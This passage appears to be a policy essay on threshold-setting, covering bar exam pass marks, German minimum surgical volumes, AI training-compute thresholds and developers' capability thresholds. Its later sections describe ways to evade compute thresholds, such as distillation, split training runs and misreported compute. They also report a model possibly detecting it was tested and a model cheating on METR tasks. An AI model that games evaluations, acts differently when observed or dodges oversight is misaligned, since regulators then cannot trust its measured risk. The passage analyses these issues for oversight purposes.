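NextGen is scored from 500 to 750. Six states and four island jurisdictions gave it for the first time in July 2026, to 2,640 candidates, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) advises states to set their pass marks between 610 and 620. It converts old marks between 260 and 270 by adding 350, so 260 becomes 610. NCBE based the advice on the expert panel, people who had taken both exams, and predicted pass rates.

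The ABA Journal's *NCBE offers scoring range on new bar exam* reported that some people wanted more information about the range. The new range matches the old one exactly, so it is reasonable to ask how much the expert panel influenced it. But the match has a practical benefit. NCBE's *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen UBE* (2025) notes that more than forty jurisdictions let lawyers transfer their scores, and the matching range allows this to continue.

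States are free to choose within the range, but each must still set one passing score. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists 25 jurisdictions' choices, all within the range. If we count Oregon's long-term score, 21 of them chose 610, 616 or 620, the equivalents of 260, 266 and 270 on the old scale. Illinois raised its standard with the change, from 266 to the equivalent of 270. Oregon set 615 for July 2026 only and 620 after that, so a 617 was enough to pass in July but won't be at the next exam.

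### Whether higher marks protect clients

The main argument for a high mark is that it protects the public from bad lawyers. *Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) tested this with discipline records from up to 48 jurisdictions for 2013 to 2018. Jurisdictions with higher marks did not have significantly fewer complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions per 1,000 lawyers. Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* describes another paper, by three of the same researchers, that reached the same conclusion. That paper covers the same years and kind of records, so it adds little independent support.

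This kind of comparison could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a lower pass mark gives a state 5% more lawyers, and each extra lawyer is twice as likely as the others to face discipline. The state's discipline rate would then rise by only about 5%. Rates of public discipline differ as much as tenfold between states, partly because states investigate lawyers differently, so nobody would notice such a small change. The change would also take decades to appear in full, because most of a state's lawyers qualified years ago.

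Anderson and Muller reached the opposite conclusion from the public records of California lawyers. They estimated the chance that a lawyer would face discipline within 35 years of qualifying:

| Bar exam score | Estimated chance of discipline |
|---|---|
| 1552 (average for people who pass at the first attempt) | 3.7% |
| 1440 | 8.8% |
| 1350 | 16.8% |
| 1330 | 19% |

The estimated risk rises gradually as scores fall, with no jump at 1440. But Anderson and Muller didn't have individual scores, so they assigned each lawyer the estimated average score for their law school. As a check, they used the month lawyers joined the bar to separate those who passed on the first attempt from those who needed several. About 3.8% of the first group and 12.6% of the second had faced discipline after 35 years, which fits the model well.

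Anderson and Muller don't claim that low scores cause misconduct. Lawyers from lower-scoring schools may more often work alone for individual clients, and that kind of practice leads to most discipline.

A third approach is to look at lawyers who never had to take the exam. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public*, Rozema (2021) studied four law schools whose graduates could get a licence without an exam until the 1980s. Until roughly the second decade of their careers, graduates who had qualified without the exam received public sanctions at similar rates to those who had passed it. Moving a pass mark by a few points is a much smaller change than abolishing the exam. However, many of these graduates would probably have passed anyway, so the study doesn't isolate the people a higher mark would exclude.

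The evidence fits a gentle slope better than a flat line, and none of it suggests a break near the marks that states use.

Critics also object that discipline is a poor measure of competence. Winick and colleagues cite a finding by Leslie Levin and two co-authors that only about 4% of sanctions concerned competence, while 20% were for failing to communicate with clients. If discipline hardly measures competence, Winick and colleagues' result doesn't show that the pass mark is irrelevant to competence, and Anderson and Muller's doesn't show that the exam keeps out incompetent lawyers.

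Ratings from people who have worked with a lawyer are a more direct measure of performance. In Nevada, lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on their first attempt at the bar exam were rated only about 0.1 points higher by supervisors and 0.2 points higher by judges, on a five-point scale. But all the rated lawyers had eventually passed, so the ratings can't show how people who never passed would have performed.

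### Who passes at a lower mark

The effects on candidates are much clearer. Winick and colleagues used the scores of 85,727 people who took the California exam between 2009 and 2019 to count how many would eventually have passed at different pass marks. The figures for Black and White candidates at 1350 are calculated from the increases the study reports.

| Pass mark | All candidates | White candidates | Black candidates | Gap in percentage points |
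|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1440 | 75.8% | 80.5% | 53.1% | 27.4 |
| 1390 | 80.2% | 84.4% | 59.7% | 24.7 |
| 1350 | 86.0% | 89.5% | 70.1% | 19.4 |
| 1300 | 90.9% | 93.7% | 79.2% | 14.5 |

Lowering the pass mark from 1440 to 1350 would have increased the number of new Black lawyers by 32% and new White lawyers by about 11%. The gap in pass rates narrows mainly because fewer people in either group score near a lower mark. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between the two groups is 0.78 standard deviations at 1440 and 0.72 at 1300, so the underlying difference in scores is almost the same at both marks. The simulation assumes that candidates would have studied just as hard for a lower mark.

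With a pass mark of 1350, another 8,734 people would have become lawyers. If Anderson and Muller's model is right, about 13% of them, or roughly 1,100, would face discipline within 35 years, and about 7,600 would not. Whether the lower pass mark would be better depends on how much harm the 1,100 would do and how many clients would otherwise have had no lawyer.

### Minimum numbers of operations in Germany

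Germany has had binding minimum volumes for certain operations since the early 2000s. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), whose members represent doctors, hospitals and health insurers, sets these minimums. According to AOK, a group of public health insurers, a hospital that misses a minimum generally may not perform the operation, and the public insurers won't pay for it.

The committee has recently raised several minimums. IQTIG's *Aufruf zur Teilnahme als Expertin / Experte an einem Workshop* (2026), from Germany's institute for healthcare quality, reports an increase in the minimum for complex oesophageal surgery from 10 to 26 operations a year at each hospital site. The minimum for pancreatic surgery has been 20 since the start of 2025. G-BA's *Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Mindestmengenregelungen* (2025) set the minimum for total knee replacements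 at 150, up from 50 a decade earlier.

Regulators count operations partly because the number is easy to measure, while a small hospital has too few deaths to judge it by. If a hospital performs 20 operations a year with a true death rate of 8%, it has no deaths in 19% of years and three or more in 21%. A hospital with the same volume and twice that death rate still has two deaths or fewer in 36% of years.

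The exact number is harder to justify. AOK (2025) says studies clearly show that results improve the more often a team performs certain operations, but a gradual improvement gives no reason to expect a jump at 20. As with the 65% threshold for warfarin, a difference between hospitals above and below 20 wouldn't prove that a jump exists. To look for one, researchers have to model volume as continuous. Before it chose 150, the G-BA commissioned an analysis of volume and outcomes for knee surgery, IQTIG's *Datenauswertung zu Mindestmengen zu Kniegelenk-Totalendoprothesen (Knie-TEP)* (2025).

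Suppose a regulator is setting a minimum surgical volume, and death rates fall gradually as hospitals perform more operations. In this hypothetical example, a hospital's death rate is 6% plus 40 percentage points divided by the number of operations it performs a year. When a small hospital stops performing the surgery, its patients go to one that performs 50 operations a year and has a death rate of 6.8%.

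| Operations a year at the small hospital | Death rate there | Deaths avoided per 1,000 patients who move |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.7% | 19 |
| 25 | 7.6% | 8 |
| 35 | 7.1% | 3 |

Each increase in the minimum surgical volume saves fewer lives per patient who has to travel farther, but the benefit doesn't stop at any particular number. The regulator has to decide how many longer journeys to accept for each life saved.

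### Closures and incentives near the minimum

A minimum has little effect unless somebody enforces it. The German science news service idw reported that 63% of the hospitals that operated on the oesophagus in 2015 missed the minimum of ten operations, and 15% of those that replaced knees missed the minimum of 50.

AOK lists 286 sites that may perform pancreatic surgery in 2026, nearly a third fewer than in 2023, and attributes the fall to the higher minimum volume. The fall shows that hospitals are obeying the rule. One of AOK's directors said it showed that minimum volumes work, but AOK would have to compare patients' survival before and after the change to show that they benefit.

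The fall in the number of sites also gives a rough estimate of the extra travel. If about 420 sites were scattered at random across Germany and a random third of them stopped operating, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one would rise from about 15 to 18 kilometres. The actual increase depends on which sites stop. If a city loses one of its four hospitals, hardly anyone travels much further, but a rural district that loses its only one may be an hour from the next. The extra distance also matters more to relatives who visit every day than to a patient who makes the journey once.

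Random variation in patient numbers makes a minimum surgical volume stricter than it looks, especially when the minimum is low. Suppose patients arrive independently, so that a hospital's yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the regulator judges each year separately.

| Operation | Minimum | Average needed to reach it in 95% of years | Extra above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 20 | 28 | 40% |
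| Oesophagus | 26 | 35 | 34% |
| Total knee replacement | 150 | 171 | 14% |

A hospital that averages 22 pancreatic operations a year would miss the minimum in about 30% of years, so it has a strong reason to find a few more patients late in the year. Extra effort to pass a law exam is usually harmless because candidates study more, but extra effort to reach a surgical minimum can mean operating on someone who would have been better off without an operation. A regulator should therefore check whether unusually many hospitals report volumes just above the minimum.

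Hospitals may also be able to reach a minimum by choosing operations that count towards it. The G-BA's catalogue of minimums (G-BA, 2026) lists total and partial knee replacements separately. A surgeon who is five short of 150 total replacements may have a reason to replace the whole joint when a partial replacement would do. A fall in partial replacements at hospitals close to the minimum would be a warning sign.

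The effect of a minimum also depends on why busy hospitals do better. If surgeons improve with practice, adding suitable patients makes a hospital safer. If busy hospitals are busy because good hospitals attract more patients, extra operations don't improve quality, but patients still benefit from being moved to the better hospitals. IQTIG has been evaluating the higher minimum for oesophageal surgery for the G-BA, and in June 2026 it was looking for experts to discuss the results.

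### Who should choose the number

A small change to either threshold only slightly changes the average outcome for clients or patients, but it can end a career or close a surgical department. If a department closes, its patients can have the operation elsewhere and its surgeons can move to a larger centre. A candidate who fails the exam can retake it or apply to a state with a lower pass mark, but may have large debts and no income as a lawyer in the meantime.

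Experts are well placed to estimate what happens at each possible threshold, but they have no special authority to decide how many lawyers who are later disciplined are acceptable in return for 1,000 new lawyers, or how far a patient should travel to reduce the risk of death by one percentage point. An accountable court, legislature or public committee should make those decisions. California came close to this in 2017, when the State Bar presented three pass marks and named public protection, access to justice and diversity as issues for the court.

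The groups that know most about a threshold often have something to gain from where it is set. In *Law Deans' Bar Exam Cut Score Recommendation* (González, 2024), Washington's chief justice supported a request from the deans of the state's three law schools to lower the bar exam pass mark from 270 to 260. Law schools look better when more of their graduates pass, while practising lawyers may prefer fewer competitors. Large hospitals gain patients when a higher minimum surgical volume excludes small hospitals. These groups have useful evidence, but none of them should set the threshold alone.

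Whoever sets a pass mark should explain it to the people it excludes. New York can tell a candidate who scored 265 that it has to draw a line somewhere, publish the expected results at 260, 266 and 270, and explain why it preferred one of them. It can't credibly say that the score proves incompetence, since Minnesota would license the same person. It should also collect evidence on whether it chose well. Anderson and Muller urge licensing authorities to link their own records of individual scores and discipline, which would replace the school averages with data on individuals.

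## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Lawmakers who regulate advanced AI also set thresholds on a scale with no obvious break, but the quantity they measure, training compute, has been growing several-fold every year. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

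The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. For many language models, the total is roughly 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their top speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶.

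### Why laws count operations

A regulator would rather measure how dangerous a model is, but can't test a model before it exists. Developers reserve chips well before training, so they know early whether they will cross a compute threshold, and a regulator can require checks before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is an objective quantity, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. A compute threshold also burdens few companies. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

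Compute is still only a first filter. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set sharp boundaries. So a useful threshold is a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

### The lines in law

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

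The Act provides for models that the threshold wrongly includes or misses. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and can argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

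A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the next president revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold and reserves its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the same threshold.

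Several well-known models fall between the EU and US thresholds. The figures in the table come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The developers reported the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated the other two.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
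| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

### How long a higher line delays regulation

As with the parcel companies, a higher threshold delays the crossing by the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. If the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, it doubles every log 2 / log g years, and raising the line by a factor k adds log k / log 2 doublings. The delay is therefore

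log k / log g years,

wherever the line starts.

| Yearly growth | Delay if the line doubles | Delay if the line rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 months | 1.4 years |
| 4 times | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 1.6 times | 1.5 years | 4.9 years |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so the leading developer would cross 10²⁶ about 1.4 years after 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites growth by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, or about 4.5-fold a year, which gives a delay of 1.5 years. The choice between the two thresholds therefore makes little difference to a leading developer, which would soon cross both, but this doesn't show that models at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are equally dangerous.

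The delay is also short only while training compute keeps growing quickly, and the growth rate depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If the estimates in the table are right, compute grew only about 1.6-fold a year between them, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes nearly five years. Epoch judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model from the same company.

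The formula doesn't apply to a ban, because a ban stops training compute from growing past the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them cap training compute for everyone, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If these were only reporting thresholds and compute grew fivefold a year, the highest would take effect about 4.3 years after the lowest. As bans, the lowest would have outlawed every model in the table, while the highest would have allowed them all.

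### How many models each line covers

The choice of threshold matters much more for the number of models covered. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, with median growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They then divided the part used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

| | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
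|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% interval | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

In April 2025 the lower threshold covered about 15 times as many models as the higher one. By the end of 2028, according to the median forecasts, it will cover about twice as many as the higher one, but the difference will have grown from 28 models to 84. The database behind the forecasts includes only notable models, so the true numbers may be higher.

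The number of models the EU has to supervise could be quite different from Kumar and Manning's count, which includes models that developers never release in Europe. They were also unsure whether the Act covers image and video generators, or models released before August 2025. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, generally include the generators and give developers of the older models until August 2027 to comply.

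More recent evidence also suggests that the EU's threshold covers a growing number of models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to cross it within months. In October, the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission hasn't named the companies, so outsiders can't tell how many have a model above the threshold.

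The evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all the models in the median forecast were on sale in Europe in 2028, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover nearly five models per staff member, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover just over two.

The threshold matters most to developers that will never train the largest models. If a company never uses more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a threshold above that exempts it permanently, as with the parcel company that stops growing.

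### What counts as training

Developers keep training a model after the first large run, so the compute total depends on what the regulator counts. The European Commission counts the compute used for the first run, for the developer's own later training and for generating private synthetic data (training examples that another model writes). If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission doesn't count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or synthetic data that anyone can download.

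It also leaves out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A developer could train a parent with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, distil it into a smaller model trained with 5 × 10²⁴, and release only the smaller one. The released model would be below the threshold even if it did most tasks nearly as well as the parent.

The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's model as responsible only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.6 × 10²⁴. The total is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the second company has added slightly less than a third, so neither company has the extra duties. The rule also allows larger additions to larger models. A company could add 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to Llama 3.1 405B, which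 is more than the EU's threshold, and still be under a third.

The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It says few modifications may currently meet the test. California's law instead adds compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to compute from the original training run.

### How developers could stay below a line

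The company planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could get under the EU's line by training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. Avoiding the legal duties might well be worth a slightly weaker model. A company planning 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to give up 80% of its training. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that stays just below the line will use about a fifth as much as they do one year after they reach it, so staying below means giving up more compute every year.

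Developers could also shift compute from training to inference, when the model answers questions. A model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems without extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that training triggers every existing compute regime, and that none attaches a duty to inference.

A developer could also misreport its training compute. The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, a margin equal to about two months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. A false report could understate compute by much more, because according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures.

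Splitting a training run across many sites wouldn't change the total compute a developer has to report, but it could hide the run from regulators who look for large computing centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulated training across small clusters, each below the size one proposed agreement would monitor. It found that 101 of them could match GPT-4's training compute, and 625 could match Llama 3.1 405B's. With ordinary 100-megabit connections, reaching 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much as training in one place. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, though a lower maximum would make monitoring more intrusive.

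There seems to be no documented case of a developer keeping a model below a legal compute threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. GPT-5 isn't one, because its estimated compute is well above the EU's threshold and OpenAI released it before California passed SB 53. But bunching just below the thresholds would be hard to detect, because only a few dozen models are near them and many developers don't publish their compute.

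### Whether to move the line

The best argument for a fixed line is that developers can look it up before they buy chips and check with a short calculation whether a model will cross it. The EU's procedures for contesting and designating models can correct some misclassifications. But a fixed line becomes outdated. As the largest runs grow, it covers more models that are far behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise it. There is also a reason to lower it, because improved training methods let developers build more capable models without crossing it.

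A regulator could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would be fairly steady. But a developer might not know whether its model was covered, because that would depend on a rival's compute, which may be secret.

A schedule announced in advance would avoid that problem, but how well it worked would depend on the growth forecast behind it. If the EU had set the threshold at 10²⁵ in 2023 and raised it fivefold each year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁶ in 2025 and would not have covered GPT-5.

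The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which it can do without reopening the whole law. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, but by April the Commission hadn't committed to a change. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments that took effect in July didn't suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. In September, *Beyond Training* still gave the EU's threshold as 10²⁵.

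Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would reduce the number of lagging models the Commission has to supervise, but it would also remove the presumption for GPT-5 and any later model that achieves more with less training compute. The Commission would have to find and designate these models one by one. It could instead keep requiring developers to notify it at 10²⁵, and use capability tests to decide which models need the heavier duties. Developers of weaker models would have to file a notice and have their models tested, but they wouldn't have to meet the full set of duties while arguing for an exemption.

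## Capability and risk thresholds for AI models

Regulators can use training compute to decide which AI models to examine, but not to determine which are dangerous. The companies that build the most advanced models therefore also set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. A risk threshold instead limits the harm that a developer or regulator expects from a model, for example to $1 billion of extra damage a year. Regulators care more directly about harm, but developers can test a capability before anyone gets hurt.

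### What the developers' thresholds say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability and has two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development.

The table paraphrases the thresholds of three developers. Anthropic's come from the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's, from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, are as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

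| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many well-defended systems without human help | None | Helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or does all the work itself | Lower: helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons. Upper: replaces one of the few specialists able to develop new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
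| AI research | Achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons are worded as risk thresholds, but they don't define how much harm counts as severe. This vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

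### From a capability to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all kinds of attack. They then multiply the result by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model online, higher if anyone can download it, and lower if the developer restricts access.

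For ransomware attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and a loss of $4 million from each success. They assume public access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the added attempts would succeed. The extra harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

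The same formula can turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. If a regulator allowed $1 billion of extra harm a year from this kind of attack, the highest acceptable success rate would depend on who could use the model:

| Access | Exposure factor | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | 2.5% |
| Anyone can use it online | 1 | 5% |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 0.55 | 9% |
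| Only vetted customers can use it | 0.009 | 100% |

The same limit on harm therefore gives very different limits on capability, and a model too dangerous to publish might be safe enough for vetted customers. But Anterola and colleagues guessed the exposure factors. They recommend replacing these guesses with evidence from audits, such as how often the wrong people pass a developer's identity checks.

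### A proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all developers, who could still set stricter ones. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it completes the attack with a budget of 100 million tokens, in a number of attempts fixed in advance. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws in real software and breaking into well-defended systems.

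The last column of the table shows the true success rates that are consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Model | Complete attacks | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The paper lists the success rates of the first two models as below 5%, but so few attempts can't show that. A tester would need 59 attempts without a success to rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence. GPT-5.5 crosses the proposed threshold and Opus 4.6 doesn't, although these results can't show that their true success rates differ.

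Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at any success rate above zero because they thought developers would find it harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, they also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they name, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so a model that succeeds once in ten attempts crosses the threshold.

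Because a single success crosses the threshold, whether a model crosses it depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of crossing in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The token budget also matters, because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens. The proposal fixes both in advance because a developer could otherwise run fewer attempts or allow fewer tokens to stay below the threshold.

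Anterola and colleagues also estimated the total extra harm if anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview online. The table shows how the estimate changes with their assumptions. The row with an 8.4% success rate is calculated from their figures.

| Assumption | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
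| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion |
| AI defences cancel half of the extra harm from less skilled attackers | $43.1 billion |
| AI defences cancel all of it | $18.3 billion |
| 8.4% of attacks on large companies succeed instead of 60% | $52.4 billion |
| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. The law applies it to damage from a single incident, so it is only a rough guide to acceptable yearly harm. Every estimate in the table is far above $1 billion. The estimate for vetted access is $0.32 billion, but it would exceed $1 billion if the guessed exposure factors were a little over three times too low.

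The last row shows that the harm estimate doesn't support the proposed threshold. A model that never completes the simulated attack already causes about 50 times the acceptable harm, mostly by helping less skilled criminals with phishing and fraud. Completing six in ten attacks adds only about a third to that harm. The researchers say that their threshold is based on the change from no complete attacks to some, and would still hold if the harm estimates changed. It is therefore still a capability threshold, not yet a risk threshold.

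A shared threshold would have made a practical difference in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its policy required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack but triggered no formal procedure, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but outsiders had no threshold to check them against.

### Why there is no number for biological weapons

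Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and decided they couldn't set a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If a model raises the chance of good planning from 50% to 100%, the attack's overall chance of success doubles. But if laboratory work still fails 99 times in 100, the overall chance remains below 1%.

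Existing tests of biological risk mostly measure planning and technical knowledge, on which models already score highly. The harder stages depend on physical materials and practical skill. No single test covers the whole process, can be repeated by outsiders, and is hard enough to leave room for better scores. Sophisticated biological attacks have also been so rare that forecasts of them rest mostly on expert judgement, whereas cybersecurity experts can check their forecasts against thousands of real incidents.

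Anthropic's trials, which compare how well people plan with and without a model, come closest to testing the whole process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.5 would have crossed a threshold of 1.9. But the trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 probably means little. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, which could be chance or a sign that the model detected that it was being tested.

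Anterola and colleagues describe a future threshold that would require expert estimates nobody has yet produced. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each of the difficult stages and how uncertain they are, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in the chance of success exceeded a ratio fixed in advance.

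### A threshold for the speed of AI progress

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure progress instead of harm. A company would cross their proposed threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months.

These figures were chosen to reconcile OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. A company that doubles its pace for a year makes two years of progress in one, so it gains an extra year. At five times the usual pace, it gains four extra months every month, so it gains the same extra year in three months.

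One test of the rule applied it to Mythos Preview, using a capability index that combines many tests. Mythos scored 161, and Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when Anthropic released it 134 days earlier. That is an improvement of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 between two earlier Anthropic models. This ratio is well below 5.

Small errors in the scores wouldn't change this result. If both scores were off by two points in opposite directions, the ratio would be between 2.0 and 3.3. The choice of ratio matters more, since Mythos would have crossed a threshold of 2 over the same period.

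The two companies' thresholds are also equivalent only for the periods the researchers chose. A company that progressed at three times the usual pace for a year would gain two extra years of progress, twice what Anthropic's threshold requires, but never reach five times the pace. A common minimum should probably limit total extra progress as well as speed.

Developers can also lower the measured speed by delaying a release. Suppose a new model comes out 134 days after its predecessor and scores 31 points higher, a rate 5.2 times the earlier trend. If the company delays the release by two months, the ratio falls to 3.6. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date the model became available inside the company, and they suggest that outside auditors may have to check that date.

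### A flat range or an unknown curve

None of these results shows that harm is flat across a range of capabilities. In the cyber estimates, each extra ten percentage points of success against large companies adds $3 billion of harm, because the formula assumes that harm is proportional to success. Nobody has measured the real curve, and for biological weapons, researchers don't even have estimates for most of it.

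A developer can't defend a lenient threshold by saying that the exact number hardly matters. Uncertainty about how outcomes change with the threshold is a reason for caution, as is uncertainty about how far a fish stock can fall before it is in danger.

Measurement error can also be larger than any plausible disagreement about where to set the threshold. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR considered none of these figures robust.

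For any threshold between 12 and 270 hours, the scoring rule would determine whether this model crossed it. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings, which would equal a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months. Regulators debating whether to choose 40 or 80 hours should first agree on how to score cheating.

### Treating a model as over the line

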